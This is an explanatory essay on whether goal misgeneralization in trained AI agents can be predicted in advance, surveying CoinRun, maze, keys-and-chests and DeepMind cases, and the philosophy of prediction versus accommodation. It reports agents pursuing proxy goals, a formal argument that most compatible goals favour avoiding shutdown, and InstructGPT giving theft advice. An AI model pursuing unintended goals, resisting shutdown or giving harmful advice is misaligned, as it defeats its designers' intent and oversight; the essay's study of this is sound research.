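# Predicting goal misgeneralization in advance: how the documented cases were made, what a preregistered test requires, and whether any theory has passed one

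## What goal misgeneralization is and what there is to predict about it

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles.

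They used reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses actions, the environment returns a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. In CoinRun, only the coin gave a reward, so reaching it was the intended goal, the one the designers wanted the reward to teach. Moving right was a proxy goal, a different goal that earned the same or nearly the same reward in training. It did so because the coin was at the right-hand end of the training levels. The coin's position was a correlate, a feature of the training environment that goes along with reward there but not in the test environment. Levels with the coin elsewhere were out of distribution, meaning that the agent encountered no situations of that kind in training.

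The CoinRun agent's reward was correct, and the agent scored badly by it. This differs from cases in which designers reward the wrong thing and an agent exploits the mistake, scoring well while doing something nobody wanted.

### Two definitions

Two papers from 2022 define the failure, and they differ on a point that affects how anyone would score a forecast.

Langosco and colleagues define a policy (the rule by which an agent turns observations into actions) as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns low reward in the test environment while still looking goal-directed. To make "looking goal-directed" precise, they compare two explanations of the path the agent takes. Either the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward function, or it comes from a "device", a policy that optimizes nothing in particular. The path's probability under each explanation is an average over all the candidate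 reward functions or all the candidate devices, with weights fixed beforehand. A policy with low test reward counts as misgeneralizing its goal if its test paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation.

Langosco and colleagues applied the calculation to a small grid world. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent when the policy went to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 when the policy had memorized one route and wandered at random once its starting point moved. The second policy is a capability failure, because it no longer does anything sensible out of distribution. The same calculation gives a probability for each candidate goal, given the path the policy took. However, they concede that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that useful starting weights over goals are hard to define. For CoinRun, they proposed a goal that fitted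 the agent's behavior, then ran further experiments to test it against a rival goal.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) dropped the restriction to reinforcement learning and added a requirement. They call a model capable of a task if prompting or a little further training can get it to do the task well quickly, compared with teaching it from scratch. They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. This definition does not require the network to represent a goal or to want anything.

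Suppose the moved coin sat on a ledge that the agent could not reach, even after brief retraining, and the agent ran on to the end of the level. This would count as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, because an agent that cannot pursue the intended goal has not shown that it pursues the wrong one instead. A forecast that "the agent will misgeneralize" could therefore be right under only one of the definitions. Shah and colleagues' stricter definition is also harder to check, because someone has to run the tuning experiment and the definition does not specify how quickly the tuning must work. They call their account of capability provisional.

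### Why training reward leaves the goal open

In every level the CoinRun agent trained on, the coin was at the right-hand end, so going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward. More levels of that kind could have made the agent better at jumping, but they would have given it no information about which of the two goals it ought to have.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states this formally. The paper is about whether training can make an AI system report its beliefs honestly, when the system might instead learn to give the answers that its human evaluators would accept, but its lemma covers goals in general. The paper calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies under every set of conditions that occurs in training. Suppose a training method may return any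 agent that performs optimally in training, and the environment is ambiguous between the training objective and another one that diverges sharply from it elsewhere. The method may then return an agent that pursues the other objective in new conditions. The lemma doesn't give the probability of this outcome.

The two goals need not match perfectly in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers training in which a small share α of levels distinguishes the goals. Rewards are scaled so that the total return in a level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy goal loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops short of the optimum by a small margin ε, so if α is no larger than ε, the proxy-pursuing agent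 can pass as trained. If distinguishing levels make up a share β of deployment, and in each of them some proxy-pursuing policy loses more than C, then there is a policy that passes training but loses more than βC on average in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that this result, too, describes what can happen and leaves inductive bias out of the model.

Goal misgeneralization can also occur in systems without neural networks. Shah and colleagues describe a flight-booking assistant that searches for a set of preferences to explain a user's past bookings. The user, Alice, strongly prefers non-stop flights and chose one both times she booked. That preference alone explains her choices, so they are weak evidence about her other preferences. A preference for expensive night flights fits the bookings as well as her real preferences, which are the opposite. An assistant that infers the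 wrong preferences will book her the worst flight available.

Where reward does not determine which goal a network learns, Shah and colleagues attribute the outcome to inductive bias and chance. Inductive bias is the tendency of a network and its training method to learn one solution rather than another that fits the training data equally well. Chance enters through, for example, the random values a network starts from. Researchers knew that chance mattered before anyone applied the idea to goals. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined systems for vision, language and medicine. They found that models with equally good scores on held-out data of the same kind as the training data could behave very differently in practical use. In some cases the models differed only in their seed, the number that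 fixes the random choices in a training run.

So a forecast of the learned goal has to rest on some claim about inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues offer the beginnings of one. They expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because the proxy uses features that are simpler for the network or because it gives reward more often along the way. This is reasonable, but it doesn't specify how to measure simplicity for a given network, and without such a measure two people could derive opposite forecasts from it. Shah and colleagues write that their own framework "does not predict in advance" whether training will produce the intended goal or another. They hope that a better understanding of inductive bias will one day make such predictions possible.

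One might try to do without a theory of bias by treating every goal that fits the training data as equally likely. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) makes this simplifying assumption and derives a forecast from it. In the paper's scenario, an agent in a new situation can either shut down or move on to places it never visited in training. If a goal favours shutting down, its reward for shutdown can be swapped with its reward for a place the agent could revisit indefinitely. The new goal fits the training data equally well but favours avoiding shutdown, provided the agent cares enough about the future. With n such places, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it, so at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

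Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the equal-likelihood assumption, under which training places no constraint on what a model does in situations outside it. A person who comes across an unattended albino snake does not become more likely to steal it because the situation is new and there are many other things one could do with a snake. The person's experience with other people's property carries over. Thorstad argues that current AI systems likewise learn to represent the relevant features of situations, and that a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

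The CoinRun results support Thorstad's point. Krakovna and Kramar divide the game's compatible goals into two types, those that reward the coin and those that reward the end of the level, but their formal definition allows many more. Every situation with a moved coin is new, so a compatible goal can assign any reward to any place in it, and most such goals would favour neither the coin nor the end. Agents from different training runs should then head for many different places, but Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across several seeds. Something in the network or the training method consistently pushed agents toward that behaviour, and a theory worth testing would have to identify it.

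Watching the agent more closely cannot fully replace such a theory. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds on what behavioural data alone can reveal about how an agent will act in new environments, assuming the agent acts on an internal model of the world. A forecaster can also use other information, such as the network's design or the sequence of tasks it trained on. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, frame the problem as predicting behaviour in new environments from training history, and write that a principled understanding is still missing.

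### Four things one might forecast

"Predicting goal misgeneralization" can mean at least four different things, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another:

1. whether the agent will learn any proxy goal at all, rather than the intended one;
2. which of several listed proxies it will pursue;
3. how often it will pursue a given proxy, or how much variety in training it takes to prevent this;
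4. a proxy that nobody has listed.

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal. Training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust abilities, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. They add that almost every real problem meets both conditions, so checking them does little to show which cases will go wrong. A forecaster would also want to start from the ordinary rate of failure, but nobody knows it. Many of the published cases can't be used to estimate that rate because researchers designed them to show the failure. Shah and colleagues say this of their own cases, and suggest estimating the rate by taking features that stayed fixed in training, varying them at test time, and counting the fraction that lead to goal misgeneralization.

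It is hard to predict which of several listed proxies a system will learn. "Move right" and "go to the end wall" fit the CoinRun agent's training equally well. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and it kept going right. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during learning, gave its highest values to positions just short of the wall. Two parts of one system had learned different proxies from the same training. A theory that predicted "the wall" would have been right about the critic but wrong about the part that chooses actions, so a theory has to specify which part it is about. In another of their experiments, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem. One can't tell from the maze whether colour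 is "simpler" than shape.

Forecasters can usually tell whether a change in training will make misgeneralization more or less common. More varied coin positions in training make the agent likelier to go for the coin, as Langosco and colleagues expected and Shah and colleagues confirmed in a replication. A more informative forecast would give the failure rate for a given amount of variety, or the amount at which failures disappear. Intuition seems to be a poor guide to these numbers. When Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent with its target scattered over a region near one corner, instead of always in the corner itself, they were somewhat surprised that it kept heading for the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem compares the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy with the margin by which training falls short of the optimum. This doesn't give forecasters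 a usable threshold, because they don't know that margin before training, and below the threshold the theorem guarantees only that at least one acceptable policy misgeneralizes. A forecast of a rate also has to cover many training runs, because the result of a single run may depend on its random seed.

A proxy that nobody listed in advance is the kind a safety engineer would most want to know about, and the hardest to forecast. One of Langosco and colleagues' agents was rewarded for opening chests, which required keys, and it learned to hoard keys. A corner of the screen displayed the keys it already held, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect those. Hardly anyone listing proxies from the rules of the game would have included the inventory display. Outside games, such a list can never be complete. Shah and colleagues point out that countless features of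 the world, such as the absence of a pandemic, stay fixed throughout training, and any of them may change later. To predict an unlisted proxy, a theory would have to generate the candidate itself, in enough detail for an observer to recognize it in the agent's behaviour.

The question is whether anyone has used a theory to make any of these four forecasts correctly before seeing the result. The forecast must come first because a theory fitted to a known result has had no chance to fail.

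## What the researchers knew before each documented case

The best-known cases come from two groups. In 2021 Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and three colleagues trained the CoinRun agent, two kinds of maze agent and the agent that hoarded keys. In 2022 Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind added five cases, one of them doubtful. Other researchers had described the failure and proposed experiments on it in 2019, so some expectations were written down and dated before anyone trained these agents.

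### What people expected in 2019

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues focused mainly on networks that search for actions that score well on an internal objective, which may differ from the training objective. They imagined an agent trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red, then placed in new mazes where the doors are blue and some objects that are not doors are red. The agent might go to the blue doors or to the red objects, and they added in a footnote that it might fail to generalize at all. They did not say which outcome was most likely, and wrote that there was "currently no complete theory" of the factors involved.

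The researchers had general reasons to expect goal misgeneralization. Among the objectives that fit the training data equally well, most are wrong. Complex environments make proxies more likely, because a network that pursues a good proxy doesn't have to work out at every step what will eventually lead to reward. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with human evolution. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to reason that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less computation. Even an imperfect proxy could do better than the real objective if it left the network more computation for planning.

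evhub, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *The Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum version of one chapter (evhub is Hubinger's user name), made a bolder claim. In most cases, they expected, several wrong objectives would be simpler than any right one. A forecaster who believed this would usually bet on some proxy, but would still have to guess which.

In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) proposed training an agent where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those objectives lead to different behaviour, and recording which objectives networks favour and under what conditions. He argued that the results would show which proxies to expect, and that a clear demonstration would help persuade people that the problem was real. The experiments of 2021 were much more useful for persuading people than for showing which proxies to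 expect. In their 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues still listed the question of which proxies agents are most likely to learn as future work.

On 23 September 2019 Hubinger sketched an experiment in which an agent learns to reach the end of small mazes, marked by a green arrow, and then faces a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent might be unable to navigate the larger maze, go to its end, or go to the arrow. Hubinger guessed that networks favour proxies that are easy to pursue and simple to specify in terms of what the network observes, but he called these ideas hypotheses and wanted the experiment to test them.

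He also anticipated the main objection to the work that followed, which is that nobody should be very surprised when an agent follows the wrong reward function if the experimenter made the two identical in training. He therefore wanted an environment natural enough to show that the failure doesn't depend on such a set-up, but with proxies obvious enough for the experimenter to list them and test for each. These requirements are hard to meet together, and the later experiments mostly gave up naturalness.

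Hubinger did say which of two failures he expected experimenters to be able to demonstrate first. In one, a cleaning robot might pursue sweeping for its own sake, with clean floors as a by-product. In the other, it might pursue dirt in its dustpan, and clean the floor because that is the best way to get dirt. He expected the sweeping failure to come first because the dustpan failure requires more planning. The later cases fit this, since the CoinRun agent reaches the coin as a by-product of moving right, and the other agent opens chests in much the same way by collecting keys. But the experimenters chose environments where they could expect to get a result, so the agreement is weak evidence for Hubinger's reasoning.

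Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper, replied to the maze proposal with rough odds. He thought the agent would probably stay competent if only the arrow moved, whether it pursued the right goal or the wrong one, but would probably fail altogether if the maze also grew. He did not forecast which goal the agent would pursue. He considered that less useful to ask, because there are so many possible goals that ordinary training was almost bound to produce a wrong one.

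### CoinRun

Koch and Langosco each had the idea of demonstrating the failure in a trained agent. Their colleague Lee Sharkey suggested using Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games that generate new levels automatically, and came up with the CoinRun experiment. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) reported the first results, and the group extended them in its 2022 paper.

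Standard CoinRun already contained the correlate, because it always puts the coin at the far right. The researchers trained on it unchanged, using 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps. But they chose the game, and they built the test levels "to induce an objective robustness failure", their name at the time for goal misgeneralization. They were looking for this outcome, but they recorded no estimate of how likely it was.

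A forecaster who had looked inside a CoinRun agent might well have expected it to keep pursuing the coin after the coin was moved. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues examined such an agent and found that the coin seemed to raise the network's estimate of future reward. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, the forum post announcing the new results, jbkjr (Koch's user name) and Langosco (2021) repeated the analysis on levels with a moved coin and found that the coin generally no longer raised the estimate.

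Hilton accepted that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level. He also pointed out that the network was trained on the original CoinRun but tested on levels from the slightly different Procgen version, so the test was further from training than the experimenters may have realized. Even so, the episode suggests that inspecting a network on its training levels can mislead anyone trying to forecast its goal, because the coin and the end wall appear together there, and a feature that seems to detect one may depend on the other.

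Koch and colleagues at first described the proxy both as "move right" and as reaching the end of the level, and their results did not settle which was correct. Sharkey later tested the agent with a permeable end wall. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall, which showed that "move right" was the correct description. A prediction that "the agent will go to the end wall" would therefore have looked correct on the 2021 evidence but wrong after Sharkey's test.

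The researchers varied the training by placing the coin at a random position in 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of levels. They correctly predicted the direction of the effect but gave no advance figure for its size, which was large. Adam Shimi noted in a comment on the forum post that randomizing the coin's position in 2 percent of levels was enough to cut the failure rate to about a third.

Shimi also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often when some training coins were placed at random. He suggested that training with a few random coins might teach the network that going right is not enough without making it competent at a better strategy. If so, goal misgeneralization fell partly because more agents were incompetent, and a forecast of the failure rate would need to specify how to count the agents that got stuck.

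When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, they varied the coin's range instead. Agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level later found coins anywhere in the level. The researchers also tested the original agent, which had trained with the coin fixed at the end, on levels where the coin was invisible. It earned almost the same reward as with visible coins, so it had collected those coins by running into them by chance.

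### The two mazes

The first maze experiment, Maze I, comes from Hubinger's sketch, but Koch and colleagues swapped the roles of object and place. In the sketch, the agent is rewarded for reaching the end of the maze, and a visible arrow is the possible proxy. Koch and colleagues rewarded their agent for reaching a visible piece of cheese, and the cheese's location was the possible proxy. They created this correlation themselves by changing the training version of the game so that the cheese, which the standard game places at random, was always in the upper right corner. When they returned the agent to the standard game, it ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

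Anyone who had read Hubinger's sketch as a forecast that networks follow visible markers rather than places would have been wrong. His hypotheses about simple proxies don't predict which goal the agent would learn either, because the cheese is simple to specify in terms of the image on the screen and "up and to the right" is simple in terms of the agent's moves. After seeing the results, Koch and colleagues proposed that simplicity of movement had determined the outcome in both CoinRun and the maze. They may be right, but the 2019 discussion gave no reason to rank simple movements above simple images, and the same general idea would also have explained an agent that went for the cheese.

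Shimi doubted that the two cases were so alike, because finding the corner of a maze is much harder than moving right. He granted that finding the corner only had to be simpler than finding the cheese, but he wondered whether a proxy that was only slightly simpler than the intended goal would take fewer varied examples to correct. If so, the difference in simplicity would be useful for forecasting how much variety training needs.

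The results don't support it. "Move right" should have had the larger advantage, yet placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels did much to correct it, and Shah and colleagues corrected it by spreading the coin over the last fifth of the level. The corner goal, by contrast, persisted when the cheese was scattered near the corner. The games and training set-ups differ in other ways, so the results don't refute it, but nobody had a rule that would have predicted both outcomes.

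In Maze II, the experimenters made the agent choose between two visual cues, colour and shape, without predicting which it would follow. It followed colour in both the 2021 version and the 2022 version, which used different objects. The experimenters presented the result as an illustration of how inductive bias decides such cases. Whether it counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted. Koch and colleagues remark that going for a yellow star instead of a red gem would be undesirable in a gem-collecting agent, but the training reward did not distinguish collecting gems from collecting yellow things.

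### Keys and Chests

Matthew Barnett made the most specific forecast in the series. A few days after Hubinger's maze proposal, he described a game in which an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, with a reward for each chest opened. If chests are plentiful in training and keys are scarce, the agent can concentrate on keys, because it will run into a chest on the way to the next key. Barnett hoped the agent would learn to collect as many keys as possible. He predicted that in a maze with many keys and few chests, it would spend its time collecting keys and earn no reward.

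He also suggested scoring the outcome by writing two programs by hand, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible, and seeing which one the trained agent resembled more. This is better than judging the agent's goal from a few videos.

Barnett's readers saw that the experiment might not produce goal misgeneralization. One of them noted that an agent able to see the whole maze might learn to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, which scores well in both versions of the game. The same reader thought misgeneralization was more likely if the agent could see only a small patch around itself, but guessed that even then it would open any chests it came across.

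Koch and colleagues built the game two years later by adapting another Procgen game. They used twice as many chests as keys in training and reversed the ratio in the test. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Barnett had named the right proxy but was too pessimistic about the chests. The agent did open some, as his reader had guessed. Nobody had mentioned the inventory display, which distracted the agent in some episodes.

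The experimenters described the agent as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". Shimi suggested instead that it collects all the keys and then opens all the chests. Both descriptions fit much of the same behaviour, but they differ on whether the agent pursues the intended goal at all once the keys run out. A forecast that the agent would pursue "keys" is vague enough to count as correct under either description.

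So there is one public, dated forecast of a named proxy, Barnett's, which was made before the experiment and was largely correct. It could have failed, as his reader's argument shows. But Barnett chose the ratio of keys to chests so that training would reward this proxy, and wrote that the failure would emerge only if training used such a version of the game. His success is evidence that he understood his own game, but much weaker evidence that he could have named the proxy in a game somebody else had designed for another purpose.

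### The DeepMind cases

Shah and colleagues designed three of their five cases by hand, and they report no forecasts for any of them.

Monster Gridworld is a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains a point for collecting an apple and loses a point for colliding with a monster, unless it holds a shield, in which case the collision destroys the monster and uses up the shield. Collecting shields correlates with reward in training because the episodes last only 25 steps, and monsters are almost always present for that long. In 200-step episodes, the trained agent often destroys all the monsters and then keeps collecting shields it no longer needs.

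After the monsters were gone, the agent collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on long episodes, but it didn't ignore apples. Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum between the intended goal and "always prefer shields". A forecaster who had to choose between those two goals could not have been right. Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

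The training data were enough to identify the right goal, since the agent sometimes ate apples and never earned anything for picking up a shield. Hubinger and colleagues had described in 2019 how an agent could still learn the wrong goal in such a case. In their example, a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and the reward arrives with the light. The delay shows that the reward is for the light, but an agent that pursues button presses behaves just like one that pursues light, and training selects agents by their behaviour. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a network will learn the right goal just because the data identify it.

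Tree Gridworld has no separate test stage. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more are standing. With nine trees left, the chance that a new one appears in a given step is about 29 percent. With one tree it is about 9 percent, and with none it is one in a million. While the agent is bad at chopping, chopping faster always earns more points. Once it becomes good at it, it chops down every tree in most of its environments, earns almost nothing for a long period, and eventually learns to leave some trees standing.

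Shah and colleagues saw the same pattern in runs with other random seeds. They classify it as goal misgeneralization by considering the agent just before the collapse, when its experience fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Anyone who knew the regrowth formula could have guessed that a learner would chop trees faster than they regrow. It would have been harder to forecast how long the barren period would last and whether the agent would recover. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent could not recover because the trees never grew back.

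For the third case, the researchers used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, without any reinforcement learning. They gave it ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns, in which a computer asks a person for the values of the unknown letters in a sum and then gives the answer. Given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model output "What's 6?" before the answer, although its instructions were to give the value once all the variables were known.

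At least two wrong rules fit the ten examples: asking two questions every time, and asking at least one every time. The model asked one question when there was one unknown and three when there were three, so it had not learned the first rule. The second rule describes what it did, but Shah and colleagues identified that rule from the results. They had deliberately put two unknowns in every example, and the examples alone give little reason to expect one rule rather than the other.

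### Cases that nobody designed

Shah and colleagues describe their fourth case as found "in the wild". They learned of it from Edward Hughes, a member of another DeepMind team that had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world. For part of the time, a partner bot that knew the order accompanied the agent so that the agent could learn by following it. The reward depended only on the agent's own visits. When the team paired the agent with a bot that deliberately went to the wrong spheres, the agent followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent kept following the bot even though it could observe its own negative rewards.

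This case is closer than the others to what a forecaster would face in practice, because nobody set up the training to demonstrate goal misgeneralization. But the team did deliberately encourage the agent to learn from its partner. They gave it a partner that was always right and also trained it to predict the partner's position. Someone who read that description before the test could reasonably have predicted that the agent would follow a bad partner, but Shah and colleagues don't report that anyone did. The original team suggested training with a wider range of partners as a remedy, so they understood the cause at least after they had seen the behaviour.

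The fifth case is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculate that it had mostly trained on innocent questions, where informative answers were always good, and so learned to inform people regardless of harm. However, OpenAI had told the people rating the answers to put helpfulness first. They may therefore have preferred harmful answers during training, in which case the model was doing what it had been rewarded for. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were inconsistent. Shah and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether this is goal misgeneralization, and a forecast about it can't be scored until someone establishes what the training rewarded.

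Image classifiers offer more cases in which nobody planted the correlate, if a classifier can have a goal in Shah and colleagues' sense, as they suggest. One system for judging skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. A system for detecting pneumonia was more likely to report it in X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. The developers were not trying to demonstrate a failure, and the correlates came with the data. But researchers noticed these correlates after training. In a third example, a classifier used snow to separate wolves from huskies, but the experimenters had deliberately planted that correlate through their choice of pictures.

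These medical cases suggest that a fair test might use ordinary datasets, which contain correlates that nobody chose. Before a network trains, a forecaster could try to name the correlates it will use. The cases also show that the list of candidates would be long, and that some, such as rulers, are hard to think of until someone has mentioned them.

### Existence proofs

These experiments were not designed to test advance predictions, so it would be unfair to fault them for not doing so. jbkjr and Langosco wrote that they hoped to convince machine-learning researchers that goal misgeneralization exists, though this might already seem obvious to many readers of the forum. One competent agent pursuing the wrong goal under a correct reward is enough to show that, even if the experimenter arranged the circumstances. The International AI Safety Report 2026 still uses the coin example to illustrate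 the problem.

The result was also not guaranteed. When the coin and the cheese were moved, the agents might still have gone for them, or might have broken down, as Shah had expected a maze agent to do in a larger maze. It was a real finding that the agents kept their abilities but did not pursue the intended goals. Koch and colleagues also answered Hubinger's worry about triviality. They conceded that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to pick out the coin when training never separated it from the end of the level, but replied that this is exactly the difficulty, and that complex environments are likely to contain many pairs of features that training never separates.

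The argument is good, but "likely to contain many such pairs" is a claim about frequency, and a handful of chosen games can't establish it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own designed examples, but they expect inductive bias to make either the intended or the unintended goal much more likely in a typical case. If they are right, a theory could try to predict which goal that is, a question these experiments barely examined.

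The table shows what people had forecast in each case, for each of the four kinds of forecast. "None" means that the experimenters reported no forecast and the 2019 discussion contains none for that case.

| Case | Source of the correlate | Any proxy at all? | Which listed proxy? | How often, or how much variety? | An unlisted proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Came with the game; experimenters chose the game and built the test | Experimenters aimed for it but gave no odds | None | Direction only, and correct | None |
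| Maze I | Planted, after Hubinger's idea | One of three outcomes Hubinger listed | None for this version | Experimenters expected variety to help more than it did | None |
| Maze II | Two planted cues | Does not apply: the agent had to choose between cues | None | None | None |
| Keys and Chests | Planted, to Barnett's design | Barnett expected it, correctly | Barnett named keys, correctly | Barnett expected few or no opened chests; the agent opened some | None; the inventory display was a surprise |
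| Monster Gridworld | Planted through episode length | None | None | None | None |
| Tree Gridworld | Built into the regrowth rule | None | None | None | None |
| Linear expressions | Planted in the ten examples | None | None | None | None |
| Cultural transmission | Part of a design with another purpose | None | None | None | None |
| InstructGPT | Unclear | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |

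## Why it matters that the prediction comes first

Koch and colleagues saw the maze agent run to its corner before they proposed that networks favour simple movements. The same result would seem to support the idea better if they had written it down before training the agent. Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about whether this impression is correct. They call it prediction when someone derives a result from a theory before anyone has observed it, and accommodation when someone fits a theory to a known result.

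The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell thought a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. Mill answered that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" but should not carry much weight with scientists. John Maynard Keynes later suggested that Whewell's view is tempting because people who propose a hypothesis before they have the data usually have some other reason for it, and that reason adds to the support from the data. Keynes held that proposing a hypothesis first adds nothing if it was only a guess.

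Mill and Keynes held that evidence supports a theory equally well whether it was found before or after the theory was proposed. According to Douglas and Magnus (2013) in *State of the field*, no one still defends the opposite extreme, that only predictions count. That view fails in simple cases. If someone draws many tickets from an urn and uses the sample to estimate the share of black ones, the sample supports the estimate even though the estimate was based on it.

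Patrick Maher's thought experiment shows why timing still seems to matter. One person writes down the results of 100 coin tosses in advance, and the first 99 turn out right. Another watches the same 99 tosses, copies them down and adds a guess about the last. Most people would trust the first person more about the 100th toss. Maher argues that the probability of guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is (1/2)^99, so the first person very probably has a reliable method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. The first person's advantage then almost disappears, because anyone can see the pattern.

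In Maher's example, timing is useful as a sign of something an observer can't check directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this view weak predictivism, as opposed to the strong view that prediction is better in itself. Goal misgeneralization is more like Maher's irregular sequence than Lange's alternating one. Agents followed a direction instead of an object in one game and colour instead of shape in another, and the cases show no pattern plain enough for readers to judge a proposed rule without asking how its author arrived at it.

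### Freedom to adjust the theory

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, or fitting the accidents in the data along with the real pattern. A complicated enough curve can pass through almost any set of points, but it will predict new points badly because it also fits the errors in the old ones.

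They rely on a formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how accurately a model will predict new data:

log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. With natural logarithms, an extra parameter improves the score only if it makes the data at least 2.7 times as probable. When the score can be calculated for two theories, Hitchcock and Sober see no reason to ask which theorist predicted the data. But if nobody knows how the theorists built their theories, a theory's success on data that its theorist had not used is evidence that it is not overfitted.

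Most accounts of goal misgeneralization are too loose to score by counting their parameters. "Networks learn the simplest goal that earns reward" has no parameters to count, yet a theorist can adjust it a great deal by choosing what "simple" means. Suppose there are twenty measures of simplicity, each no better than a coin toss at picking which of two goals an agent learned. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, 56 contain eight or more heads, so any one measure has a 5.5 percent chance of getting at least eight of ten known cases right. If the measures are independent, the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is 1 − (968/1024)^20, or about 68 percent. A theorist who tried all twenty and reported the best would probably have an impressive record even though the theory was worthless. Naming the measure before the results came in would remove that advantage.

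A theorist can force a theory to fit known results without being dishonest. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Peter Lipton's argument that scientists are poor judges of whether they have done this. The goal an agent learns may also depend on its random seed, so a theory fitted after training can overfit to accidents of that training run.

### Whether the theory needed the result

For Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, it does not matter when anyone found the evidence. What matters is whether the theorist needed it to fill in something the theory left open. His main example is the wave theory of light, which does not specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. When such light passes through two slits, it forms bright and dark fringes on a screen, and the theory implies that

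λ = dX / √(X² + D²)

where λ is the wavelength, d the distance between the slits, D the distance to the screen and X the distance from the central fringe to the next. A physicist can measure everything on the right-hand side and work out λ. For someone who already accepts that light is a wave, the measurement is excellent evidence for that wavelength. It gives a doubter no reason to accept the wave theory. The doubter gets a reason only when the theory, with its wavelength now fixed, also predicts the correct pattern for a single slit.

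Worrall finds the same structure in a notorious creationist attempt to explain away fossils. A creationist who believes that God made the world in 4004 BC can add that God put bone-like objects in the rocks. If we already accept creationism, the fossils strongly support this version of it, but they give us no reason to accept creationism itself.

The maze result supports the idea of simple movements in the same conditional way. People who already believe that networks learn simple goals can infer that simple movements matter more than a simple image. But the result is no evidence for or against that general belief, which would have fitted just as well if the agent had gone for the cheese. Worrall might count CoinRun as a small independent success, even though the idea came after both results, because either game could have settled which kind of simplicity to use and the other could then have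 tested it. But that is a single success in a choice between two options, and the idea doesn't explain why another agent preferred colour to shape, since neither cue makes for simpler movements.

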